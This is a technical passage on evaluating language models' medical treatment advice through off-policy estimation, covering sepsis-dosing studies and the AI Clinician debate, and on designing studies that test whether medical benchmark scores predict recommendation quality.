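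Let π(*a* | *x*) be the probability that the model recommends treatment *a* to a patient with record *x*, and μ(*a* | *x*) the probability that the doctors give it. Importance weighting gives each patient the weight

*w* = π(*a* | *x*) / μ(*a* | *x*),

where *a* is the treatment the patient received. Suppose doctors give chemoembolisation to half of the patients like the woman with the 7 cm tumour. Alder recommends it with probability 0.1, so in Alder's evaluation her weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If Birch recommends it with probability 0.9, her weight in Birch's evaluation is 1.8. With *y* as the outcome, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death, the estimate is

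value = (sum of *w* × *y*) / (sum of *w*).

Suppose doctors gave treatment B to 100 of 1,000 comparable patients, and a model always recommends B. The 100 patients who had B each get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and the other 900 get 0. If 80 of the 100 survived, the estimate is 80%. Its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Although the study includes 1,000 patients, its estimate is only as precise as one from 100. If 76% of all 1,000 patients survived under their doctors' care, the model's apparent advantage of 4 percentage points is only one standard error.

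Throwing away 900 records seems wasteful. An alternative, often called the direct method, is to fit a model that predicts the outcome *q*(*x*, *a*) of each treatment for each patient, and then average the predictions over the treatments that the language model would recommend:

*v*(*x*) = sum over treatments of π(*a* | *x*) × *q*(*x*, *a*)

value = average of *v*(*x*) over all patients.

This estimate uses every patient and varies less by chance, but its accuracy depends on the predictions. If most of the patients who received B were young, the figures for older patients on B are extrapolations, and the confidence interval can be narrow even when they are wrong.

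The doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors:

value = average of [*v*(*x*) + *w* × (*y* − *q*(*x*, *a*))].

Suppose the outcome model predicts 70% survival on B for every patient. Of the 100 patients who received B, 80 survived rather than the predicted 70, so the model's errors add up to 10. Multiplying that sum by the weight of 10 and dividing by all 1,000 patients gives a correction of 10 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 70% to 80%.

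Now suppose the outcome model correctly predicts 80%, but the evaluator wrongly believes that doctors give B to one patient in five and uses a weight of 5. The model's prediction errors add up to zero, so the estimate stays at 80% despite the wrong weight. With both mistakes, the estimate would be 75%.

### A sequence of decisions

A care path involves many decisions, and the weights for the separate decisions multiply:

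*W* = *w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *w*ₜ.

Suppose a model always gives the same advice for the same record and agrees with the doctors half the time at each of five decisions. Only one patient in 2⁵ = 32 will have received the recommended treatment all five times. Of 1,000 patients, about 31 remain in the estimate, each with a weight of 32. If 80% of them survived, the standard error of the estimated survival rate is about 7 percentage points. With ten decisions, about one of the 1,000 patients remains.

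Gottesman and colleagues had this problem with their sepsis patients. Their test set had 3,855 people, who stayed in intensive care for an average of 13 four-hour intervals. On average, only 25 of them had received the doses that the learned policy recommended throughout their stay. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose, which is as close to real practice as a fixed rule can get, matched only 167 patients throughout. The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 intervals, because a short stay leaves fewer chances for the doctors and the policy to disagree.

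These counts include every patient whose weight is above zero. When weights vary, the effective sample size is more informative:

effective sample size = (sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²).

A hundred patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to about 4.

The doubly robust estimate also extends to sequences. The outcome model now predicts *q*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the eventual result if the patient gets treatment *a*ₜ at time *t* and whatever the language model recommends from then on. A common way to train it is fitted Q evaluation, which works backwards from the recorded outcomes. The prediction for one interval should equal any outcome recorded at its end plus the prediction for the interval after it. Let *r*ₜ be the outcome recorded after decision *t*, usually zero until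 the last one, and let γ be a discount slightly below 1, which makes later outcomes count a little less. The estimate is then

value = average of *v*(*x*₀) + sum over *t* of γᵗ × weighted average of [*r*ₜ + γ × *v*(*x*ₜ₊₁) − *q*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)].

The term in square brackets is the prediction error over one interval, and each weight is the product of the ratios up to that point. After the last decision, *v* is zero.

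An evaluator can avoid the multiplication by studying one decision, such as the first treatment for a liver tumour. Evaluating that decision with 100 patients is usually better than evaluating an entire care path with two or three. For longer sequences, Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that assign probability to several treatments, because fewer patients then have a weight of zero.

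### Overlap, confounding and timing

All of these estimates require overlap, meaning that doctors sometimes gave patients like this one the treatment the model recommends. In symbols, μ(*a* | *x*) must be above zero wherever π(*a* | *x*) is. If no 85-year-old in the records had a transplant, there is no evidence in them of how 85-year-olds fare after one, and an outcome model's estimate is a guess. Evaluators can check for overlap, at least partly, by examining the largest weights and counting the recommendations with few precedents. Dropping patients without precedents makes the estimate more reliable but excludes the advice that differs most from normal practice.

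The record must also contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome. If something is missing, confounding by indication can distort both the weights and the outcome model, so even a doubly robust estimate can be wrong. No statistical test can confirm that nothing is missing, so the evaluator has to ask doctors what they consider when they choose a treatment.

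Simplifying a complete record can create the same problem. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) shows that a dataset can safely put different patients in the same category only if the ratio π/μ for each treatment is the same for all of them. Otherwise the data may fit several values of the policy, and adding patients doesn't show which one is right.

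For example, suppose a dataset doesn't record whether tumours are small or large, and the two sizes are equally common. Doctors chose between treatments A and B by tossing a coin, and half of the patients on each treatment survived. A model recommends A for small tumours and B for large ones. If A works only on small tumours and B only on large ones, everyone would survive if doctors followed the model's advice. If A works only on large tumours and B only on small ones, everyone would die, but the dataset would be the same.

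Lee and colleagues tested their general theory mainly on data from a video app, but it has a practical consequence for hospitals. Anyone preparing a dataset for evaluating language models should keep the details that the models and the doctors respond to, even if an earlier study didn't need them.

Correct timing means the record for each decision describes the patient before treatment started. Sepsis studies often summarise each patient in four-hour blocks, which can put events in the wrong order. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient whose blood pressure collapses, who gets a vasopressor and who recovers, all within one block. The summary can then show a normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, as if the doctor had given the drug to someone who didn't need it.

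*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found in a simulated trial that policies trained on data divided into regular time blocks can adapt poorly to the irregular timing of real decisions. Standard evaluation on data divided the same way can't detect the problem, so good results could lead to a clinical trial too early.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

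The best-known medical use of off-policy evaluation predates today's language models. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a program that learned from intensive care records how to dose fluids and vasopressors. For each four-hour block, it assigned the patient to one of 750 states and chose one of 25 dose combinations. Survival counted as +100 and death as −100. The researchers built 500 versions, chose the one with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a separate US database. Importance weighting gave a median value of 84.5 for the program and 56.9 for the doctors.

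Taken literally, a value of 84.5 would mean that at most about 8% of patients would die, compared with the 16.4% who died in hospital in the test data. Halving deaths by adjusting two familiar treatments would have been extraordinary, because new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce deaths for more than a decade.

Jeter and colleagues pointed out that in most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. They attributed this to importance weighting, which gives almost no weight to patients whose doctors did something different from the policy under test. When very ill patients die despite good treatment, their deaths count against the doctors but hardly at all against a policy that would have treated them differently. They also rebuilt the program using data from 5,366 patients, and their version recommended no treatment for one patient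 during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs was misleading because it used only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias could not explain their program's score, because the program recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended doses more than 5% of the time. They also pointed out that the rebuilt version was a different model trained on a small part of the data, and that they had never presented the original as ready for patients.

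The objection to the rebuilt version is fair, because that version included only patients who had received both treatments, and one patient's chart proves little about the original. The defence of the original score is weaker. The method had rated giving no drugs above the doctors' care, and showing that the program recommended something else doesn't make the program's own score reliable. Even the "frequent" choices soon leave few comparable patients, because a choice that doctors make 5% of the time gives a weight of about 20 after one decision and 400 after two.

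Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already found in 2018 that a policy of never treating anyone scored best on one of their weighted estimates. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a similar problem with a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients. Doctors rarely do this, so those patients' weights shrink towards zero and most of the deaths disappear from the calculation. Partly for this reason, the study reported no off-policy estimates.

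The learned policies were also sensitive to technical choices. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that changing the input features, the length of the time blocks, the reward or the random seed could substantially change the doses a program learned to recommend. When Gottesman and colleagues reran the same method with a different random grouping of patients, it gave the same recommendation only 26% of the time. An estimate of outcomes under one version may therefore be of little use for predicting outcomes under another.

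### Language models choosing sepsis doses

Pei and colleagues evaluated language models on the same kind of decision. Their 500 test patients came from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, and 15.2% of them died. Every four hours, each policy chose one of the 25 dose combinations. Survival counted as +1 and death as −1, discounted by 1% per interval, so a policy's true value must lie between −1 and 1.

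Two of the policies were open language models, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-14B, used without further training. The researchers also built a system around a version of Qwen3-4B that they fine-tuned to imitate doctors. At each decision, this model produced eight suggestions, and a separate numerical program trained on patients' recorded outcomes picked the one with the best predicted result. The program favored suggestions on which its two internal predictions roughly agreed.

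| Policy | Doubly robust value (95% interval) | Outcome model alone | Effective sample size | Ratios clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 | 500 | 0% |
| Outcome-guided Qwen3-4B | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 | 1.9 | 47.1% |
| Untuned Qwen3-14B | 0.665 (0.501 to 0.954) | 0.512 | – | – |
| Untuned Qwen3-4B | 0.181 (−0.281 to 1.013) | 0.308 | 2.1 | 88.9% |
| Random doses | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 | 1.0 | 0.8% |

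The outcome-guided system's advantage over the doctors was 0.214, with an interval of 0.091 to 0.300. If this were a real effect, the death rate would fall from 15.2% to about 6% or less. Pei and colleagues say their values do not estimate changes in mortality, and the other results in the table show why.

The doubly robust value for random doses is below −1, which would be impossible even if every patient died. The outcome model alone gives 0.395, which would mean that at least about 70% of patients survive. The two figures differ because one patient has 98.8% of the total weight, so the correction added to the outcome model's figure consists largely of the prediction errors for that patient. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing new samples from the 500 patients. Any given patient is missing from about 37% of such samples, which helps explain why the interval is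 so wide. The outcome model's figure looks more plausible but is also untrustworthy, because it relies on predictions for doses that doctors rarely gave in similar situations.

The outcome-guided system has nearly the same problem. Its effective sample size is 1.9, and one patient accounts for two thirds of the final weight. Its interval is narrow mainly because the outcome model supplies most of the estimate. The resampling also kept the fitted models fixed, so the interval leaves out uncertainty in their predictions.

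The doctors' row offers a rough check on those predictions. The doctors' weights are all 1, so their doubly robust value of 0.667 should be close to the patients' actual average outcome. The outcome model alone gives 0.567, which is about 0.10 too low. This error is almost as large as the advantage over the doctors that the outcome model estimates for the guided system (0.685 − 0.567 = 0.118), even though the doctors' policy has the most data.

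To prevent extreme weights, Pei and colleagues kept the ratio π/μ for each decision between 1/20 and 20. The last column shows how often a ratio had to be adjusted to stay within these limits. If the estimated probabilities for the doctors are right, the ratio averages 1, so it can exceed 20 at most 5% of the time. Nearly all of the guided system's 47.1% must therefore be ratios below 1/20. This means that at more than 40% of decisions, the guided system gave the doctors' actual choice less than a twentieth of the probability that the doctors gave it. For untuned Qwen3-4B, the figure was more than 80%. Removing the limits hardly changed the guided system's value (0.877), but there were still very few patients whose whole treatment resembled the system's advice.

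Imitating the doctors doesn't solve the problem, because small differences at each decision add up over a long stay. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without outcome guidance was trained only to copy what doctors did, yet it had a doubly robust value of −0.108, with an interval of −0.367 to 1.411.

The guided system's advantage, if real, may have little to do with language models. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-4B with a small numerical network trained to imitate doctors, the doubly robust value was almost the same (0.880), and the outcome model's figure was slightly higher (0.711). Pei and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to the selection step. The comparison between the untuned models is more relevant to how well a language model advises by itself. Qwen3-14B had higher values than Qwen3-4B under both methods, but the doubly robust intervals overlap, and two model sizes are too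 few to relate these values to benchmark scores.

The researchers also tested the approach on 571 intensive care patients at Peking University Third Hospital, of whom 34% died. They reduced the decision to five vasopressor levels and blended each policy with the doctors' own choices until the weights were reasonably even. The guided system scored 0.387 and the doctors scored 0.330. The interval for the difference of 0.058 ran from −0.043 to 0.172, which includes zero, so the result is inconclusive.

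Random dosing at this hospital also scored 0.330, the same as the doctors' dosing. Random vasopressor doses are surely worse than a doctor's, so the blending had probably made the policies too similar to distinguish. Blending produced stable estimates, but for policies much closer to existing practice than the model's original advice. An evaluator who uses such a blend should report how much of the model's advice remains in it, and include a deliberately bad policy to check that the method can still detect one.

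### Filling the gaps with predicted outcomes

When doctors rarely gave the recommended treatment, a language model can instead predict what would have happened if they had. This predicted result is called a counterfactual outcome. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye et al., 2025) tested this approach on intravenous potassium and sodium. For example, if a patient had received 20 units of potassium, the language model had to predict what their blood potassium level would have been after 40 units.

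The team used hospital patients from MIMIC-IV who were not in intensive care. Each prompt contained the patient's condition, test results and drugs, along with a passage from the medical reference UpToDate about what affects the blood level. A formula turned the predicted level into a score between 0 and 1, and any level in the normal range scored 1. The team then added these artificial cases to the real ones and fitted the outcome model to both.

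To test the method, the researchers needed a policy whose true value they knew. They used the records of patients who had received low doses to estimate the average result among patients who had received high doses, then checked the estimate against the high-dose records in MIMIC-IV. With the most helpful language models, the artificial cases reduced the error by 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When the researchers instead used women's records to estimate results for men, who had received similar doses, the error was already close to zero, so the artificial cases could do little to reduce it.

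The improvement from adding more predictions had largely levelled off by about 700 artificial cases for potassium and 500 for sodium. Averaging the predictions of two language models was no better than using the best one. The best model differed between the two tasks, and an evaluator wouldn't know in advance which to choose because the true answer is normally unavailable.

These improvements are real, but the problem is an easy one because potassium levels respond to a dose within hours and fairly predictably. The scoring formula also gives a potassium level one unit below the normal range a score of 0.92, even though that level is dangerous, so quite large prediction errors barely affect the result. Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only outcomes based on a single blood test. It is much harder to predict how long someone with liver cancer will live on a treatment that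 few similar patients received.

Using one model's predictions to judge another model's advice also risks circularity. Suppose a language model overestimates how well immunotherapy works in patients with failing livers. It will recommend immunotherapy too often, and if it also predicts the outcomes, it will predict that those patients do well. Using a different model for the predictions helps only if it makes different mistakes, and models trained on much of the same medical literature may well make the same ones. Pei and colleagues' study faces a similar risk, although it doesn't use a language model to evaluate treatments. The program that selects treatments is separate from the outcome models that evaluate them, but both learned from the same training patients, so a misleading pattern in those records could affect both.

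A doubly robust estimate can correct such mistakes when enough patients had the recommended treatment. When nobody had it, there are no real outcomes with which to correct the predictions, and evaluators most want artificial outcomes for these cases. Before relying on artificial outcomes, an evaluator can hide the real outcomes of patients who had an uncommon treatment, have the language model predict them, and compare the predictions with the real outcomes. The evaluator should also report the estimate with and without the artificial cases, because if a model beats the doctors only when another model supplies the outcomes, the records alone do not show that its advice is better.

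## Designing a study that links benchmark scores to recommendation quality

A linking study uses one of the methods described so far to score many models' recommendations, measures the same models' benchmark accuracy, and tests whether the two sets of scores are related. Such studies are rare. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) audited 56 medical benchmarks and found only one whose developers had tested, even in a preliminary way, whether its scores were related to clinical performance.

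The protocol below has an expert panel rate advice on real records, because survival comparisons and off-policy estimates are still too unreliable to rank models.

### The claim and the models

The protocol should first state which of the three meanings of "predicts" the study will test, because each requires different data. Testing whether a high score guarantees good advice requires several models above a chosen score and a minimum standard of advice set in advance. Testing whether higher-scoring models give better advice requires models with a wide range of scores, and testing whether a model's advice improves as training raises its score requires successive versions of the same model.

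To test the ranking claim, the study should use models that differ in maker as well as in score. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of measuring how persuasive models are, is a good example of model selection. Its fifteen models come from four countries and range from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol, with some closely matched pairs in between. It cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, but a medical study should aim for about 30, as the confidence intervals below show.

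Including models of widely varying ability can make benchmark scores look more useful for choosing between similar models than they are. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that short versions of a benchmark agreed with the full version more often when the models being compared were further apart. If half of the models in a linking study are weak, the correlation may be high simply because weak models do badly at everything, which is little help to a hospital choosing between two leading models. Researchers should list the models a hospital might actually buy and report the results for that group separately.

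### Running both tests

Researchers should run the benchmarks themselves, because published scores often come from different prompts, tools and amounts of reasoning. They should test the same version of each model, with the same settings, on both the benchmarks and the patient records. If a model can search the internet while reading patient records, it should also be able to search during the benchmarks. Researchers should count a model tested at three reasoning settings as one model.

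The protocol also needs a rule for handling refusals. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) matched each MedQA question to ten hospital notes in which the doctor's assessment and plan contained the question's correct answer, either a drug or a diagnosis. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA but only 28% on the notes, where it often gave no answer. The correlation between the two scores is -0.06 across the seven models in their table, and 0.18 without GPT-4. Neither figure means much with so few models, but the rule for refusals can change the sign of the result, so researchers should choose it before they see the data.

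If the correlation is low, the researchers will want to know why. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, broke a drop in accuracy into steps, using data from a trial in which people consulted language models about medical problems. The models identified the right condition in 95% of cases when doctors had written the question, 83% with a single message written by a patient, 64% with a conversation, and 34% in the trial itself. Raman and colleagues attribute the last 30-point drop to things that no set of conversations can reveal, such as what people do with the advice. The size of each earlier drop depends on the order of the changes.

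A linking study can add intermediate tests, such as exam questions without answer options and short summaries of the real cases, before testing models on the full records. If benchmark scores predict the quality of recommendations based on the summaries but not on the full records, the models probably differ in how well they find facts in a long record, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

### Rating thousands of recommendations

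Testing 30 models on 200 patients produces 6,000 recommendations. At 20 minutes each, the rate in the Cedars-Sinai study, one reviewer would need 2,000 hours. Reviewing all the recommendations for one patient together would save time, but many researchers will still want to use a language model as the judge.

AI judges can disagree considerably with one another. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) had several models grade the completeness of the same medical answers and found low to moderate correlations between their scores. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) related 34 models' multiple-choice ability to scores on their open-ended answers, using both a general and a medical model as judges to reduce the risk of bias from either one.

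A judge whose error rates differ between models distorts a comparison more than one that is equally inaccurate for all of them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example that could apply to two versions of a medical model. The true share of good answers rises from 63% to 65%. The judge recognises 95% of bad answers from either version, but 90% of good answers from the old version and only 87% from the new one. The measured share of good answers therefore falls by 0.25 points instead of rising by 2, and adding more cases would only make the wrong result look more certain.

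A reasonable compromise is to have the panel rate a random sample of each model's advice, then compare the AI judge's ratings with the panel's separately for each developer. If the judge rates one developer's models more harshly than the panel does, its scores can't be used to rank the models.

### Sampling error in the benchmark

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

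1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

A score of 80% on PubMedQA's 500 test questions has a 95% margin of error of 3.5 points in either direction. A comparison between two models is more precise when both answer the same questions, because a run of hard questions lowers both scores. Suppose two models score 80% and 82%. If they answered separate sets of 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be 4.9 points. If they answered the same set, with one model right and the other wrong on 60 questions, it would be 3.0 points, so the 2-point gap could still be due to chance.

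These formulas treat the questions as independent. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that a model's results on related questions tend to be correlated, and that accounting for this can change how models rank on major benchmarks. If the 500 questions came in groups of five similar ones, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the margin would grow from 3.5 to about 4.7 points.

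### Leaked questions

Public benchmarks can end up in models' training text. Suppose a model would answer 80% of unseen questions correctly, but a fifth of the benchmark was in its training text and it gets all of those right. It then scores 84%. Because developers train on different text, leaks can raise some models' scores more than others and change their ranking. A leak that raised every score by 4 points wouldn't affect the correlation between scores and recommendation quality.

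Only 7% of the benchmarks in *Beyond the Leaderboard* had measures both to detect leaks and to deal with them, and 45% didn't mention the problem. Leaks have also become part of a commercial dispute. A 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine* put general models ahead of two specialist tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence replied that the benchmarks were unreliable, partly because of leaks. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but researchers can test it.

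The best way to test whether a model saw benchmark questions during training is to write new questions in the same style and compare each model's accuracy on the old and new sets. If all the models lose about 3 points on the new set, the new questions may just be harder. If one loses 10 points while the rest lose 3, that model has probably seen some of the old questions, and the study should use its score on the new set. Searching the training text for benchmark questions takes less work, but few developers publish that text.

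### Cues in the answer options

Multiple-choice questions can also give away the answer through their options. Gu, Fu and colleagues tested leading models on medical questions with images in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025 preprint; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026). They selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, then removed the image, shuffled the options, or replaced the wrong options with ones from other questions. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%.

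| Model | With image | No image | No image, options shuffled | No image, all wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 17.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 31.4% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 33.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

Without the image, four of the five models did much better than chance, while GPT-4o usually refused to answer, which was arguably the best response. The four models' advantage over chance disappeared when all the wrong options came from other questions. Exam writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so the original options probably revealed the topic and helped the models guess. Some models may also have memorised the questions.

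The evidence on shuffling is weaker. The drops in accuracy were 4 to 6 points, while each score, based on 175 questions, has a margin of error of about 7 points. According to the preprint's text, shuffling lowered every model's accuracy, but its table shows no change for o4-mini.

In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret, but the drops are large enough to suggest that the models often relied on something other than the image.

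The main concern for a linking study is whether cues help some models more than others. On 743 NEJM questions, GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 14 points with images and by 30 without them, partly because GPT-4o often refused to answer. On *JAMA* questions, removing the images lowered GPT-5's score by less than 4 points, so the effect also varies between benchmarks.

PubMedQA and MedQA are text benchmarks, so these figures don't apply to them directly, but researchers can use the same method. They can remove the patient description from each MedQA question and see how often a model picks the right answer from the options alone. They can also look at the MedQA questions that refer to a missing photograph or heart tracing, because a model that does well on them is probably using cues or memory. They can then check whether the original or modified scores better predict the panel's ratings. Gu and colleagues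 did not test whether models that withstand these changes give better advice to patients.

### How much a correlation can show

A correlation from a small number of models is very imprecise. To calculate a confidence interval for a correlation *r*, researchers convert it to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal:

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)).

With *n* models, the 95% interval on this scale is *z* ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3). Converting the two ends back gives the interval for the correlation. For an observed correlation of 0.6, the results are:

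| Models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 | -0.18 to 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.13 to 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |

With eight models, the true correlation between benchmark scores and recommendation quality could be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly perfect. Rank correlations are at least as imprecise. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation across fifteen models when the true correlation is near zero.

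The standard formula for a correlation's confidence interval divides by zero when there are only three models, so it gives no interval. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports correlations of 0.93 to 0.995 between scores on three benchmarks and scores on 100 published *JAMA* cases, each calculated from the same three models. The highest correlation comes from a benchmark on which two models tied at 53% and the third scored 51%. Even if there were no real relationship, three models would produce a correlation at least as strong as the 0.946 reported for MedQA about one time in five.

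Measurement error pulls the observed correlation towards zero. The reliability of a score is the share of the differences between models that reflects real differences rather than chance:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

The observed correlation is then approximately

true correlation × √(reliability of the benchmark × reliability of the advice ratings).

Suppose the models' true PubMedQA scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 500 questions, the sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the scores' reliability is about 0.9. With 200 patient records, where about half of the advice is acceptable, the sampling error has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the models' true recommendation quality also has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the reliability of the quality ratings is 0.5. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear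 as 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.54. Rating 800 patients instead of 200 would raise the reliability of the quality ratings to 0.8 and the observed correlation to 0.68. These figures leave out disagreement between reviewers, which would lower the observed correlations further.

Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, but they must also divide both ends of its confidence interval by the same number. The correction removes the bias from measurement error without making the estimate more precise.

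The correlation also shrinks when the models' benchmark scores are close together. If *u* is the remaining fraction of the original spread in scores, the correlation in the narrower group is

*u* × *r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*² × *r*²).

If a study includes only models with a third of the full spread in benchmark scores, a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.24, assuming a straight-line relationship with equal scatter along it. Measurement error lowers the correlation further, because it stays the same size while the real differences between models shrink. A benchmark with a reliability of 0.9 across all models has a reliability of only 0.5 in a group with a third of the true spread.

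Leading models all score high on medical licensing exams but differ more on realistic healthcare scenarios. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a *Nature Medicine* comparison in which five systems scored from 88.4% to 97.4% on US licensing exam questions and from 61.3% to 88.0% on the scenarios. Gemini led on the exam and GPT on the scenarios.

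The study should report the slope of the fitted line as well as the correlation. The slope is the number of additional recommendations the panel accepts for each extra benchmark point. If the relationship is linear, narrowing the range of benchmark scores can lower the correlation but leaves the slope unchanged. The slope therefore helps readers judge whether a low correlation means that the benchmark is uninformative or only that the models are too similar.

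### Models from the same family

All these formulas assume that each model provides independent evidence, but models from one family often share training text, design and behavior. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For two related Llama models, the rate was 97%. Among 349 models, agreement was 6.6 points higher for pairs from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more with one another, so even leading models from different companies may not be fully independent.

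If *n* models come in families of *m*, the effective number of models is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *a* × *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the correlations between members of a family on the benchmark and on the advice ratings. Thirty models from six makers, with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.75, are worth about nine independent ones. The interval around a correlation of 0.6 would then be almost as wide as for eight models. It is better to add a new maker than a sixth model from the same one. Researchers can also calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole makers instead of single models, although this works poorly with only a few makers.

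Pooling different kinds of models can produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Schultzberg constructed two groups, each with no relationship between the two measures, and got a squared correlation of 0.81 when he pooled them. In a medical study, the groups could be small open models and large commercial ones. Plotting each group in a different colour would show the problem.

### Checking the prediction on other models

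Before collecting the panel's ratings, the researchers should publish the main benchmark, the type of correlation, the exclusions and the result that would count as success. Otherwise they could try enough combinations to find a correlation by chance. Medmarks, for example, has 30 benchmarks. If none were related to recommendation quality and their results were independent, there would be a 79% chance that at least one showed a correlation significant at the 5% level.

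Researchers should then test the fitted line on models they did not use to fit it. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted lines to three models, predicted human ratings of a fourth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. The predictions were accurate, but all four models were versions of Llama 2, so the study is weak evidence about models from other companies. A harder and more useful test would leave out all of one company's models at a time.

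The results of this test should be in units a buyer can use. If the correlation is 0.6 and the models' advice ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the regression line's predictions will typically be off by 10 × √(1 − 0.6²), or 8 points, compared with 10 points for predicting the average rating for every model. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the model with the higher benchmark score will also give better advice in about 70% of randomly chosen pairs. At a correlation of 0.24, this falls to 58%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

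Researchers should also compare the benchmark with information that costs nothing, such as a model's release date, since newer models may simply do better on both tests. The partial correlation removes the part of the relationship that a third measure can account for:

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²) × (1 − *r*₂₃²)).

If benchmark scores correlate at 0.6 with recommendation quality and 0.8 with release date, and recommendation quality correlates at 0.7 with release date, the partial correlation between benchmark scores and recommendation quality, controlling for release date, is only 0.09. With 30 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.28 to 0.44, so the benchmark might still add something, but a buyer could do about as well by choosing the newest model.

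The researchers can recalculate the correlation between benchmark scores and recommendation quality while controlling for general ability, measured for example by the average score on non-medical benchmarks. That measure is imperfect, so some of the effect of general ability will remain after the adjustment. A small partial correlation is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark measures anything specifically medical.

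### Whether changes in the score go with changes in advice

Anyone who claims that raising a benchmark score improves advice is using the score much like a surrogate endpoint in medicine, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Cancer trials, for example, may measure whether a drug delays tumour growth because differences in survival take years to appear. *SurroPilot* (2026) explains that the purpose of a surrogate is to infer a treatment's effect on the true outcome from its effect on the surrogate.

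To test whether drugs that slow tumour growth more also extend survival more, researchers compare the two effects across many trials. Showing that patients with slower-growing tumours live longer is not enough to establish this. In a linking study, each model update takes the place of a trial, and researchers compare the change in the model's benchmark score with the change in the quality of its treatment recommendations.

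The table shows four invented models before and after an update.

| Model | Benchmark | Acceptable advice | Change in benchmark | Change in advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% to 80% | 40% to 41% | +10 | +1 |
| B | 75% to 78% | 45% to 50% | +3 | +5 |
| C | 85% to 95% | 55% to 54% | +10 | -1 |
| D | 90% to 92% | 58% to 63% | +2 | +5 |

Benchmark scores and the quality of advice have a correlation of 0.84 across all eight versions, but the changes in each after an update have a correlation of -0.96. A buyer could therefore use the benchmark to choose among these models, but a developer who used it to judge updates would favour the wrong ones. This pattern could arise if the updates trained models A and C on exam questions but made B and D better at interpreting patient records.

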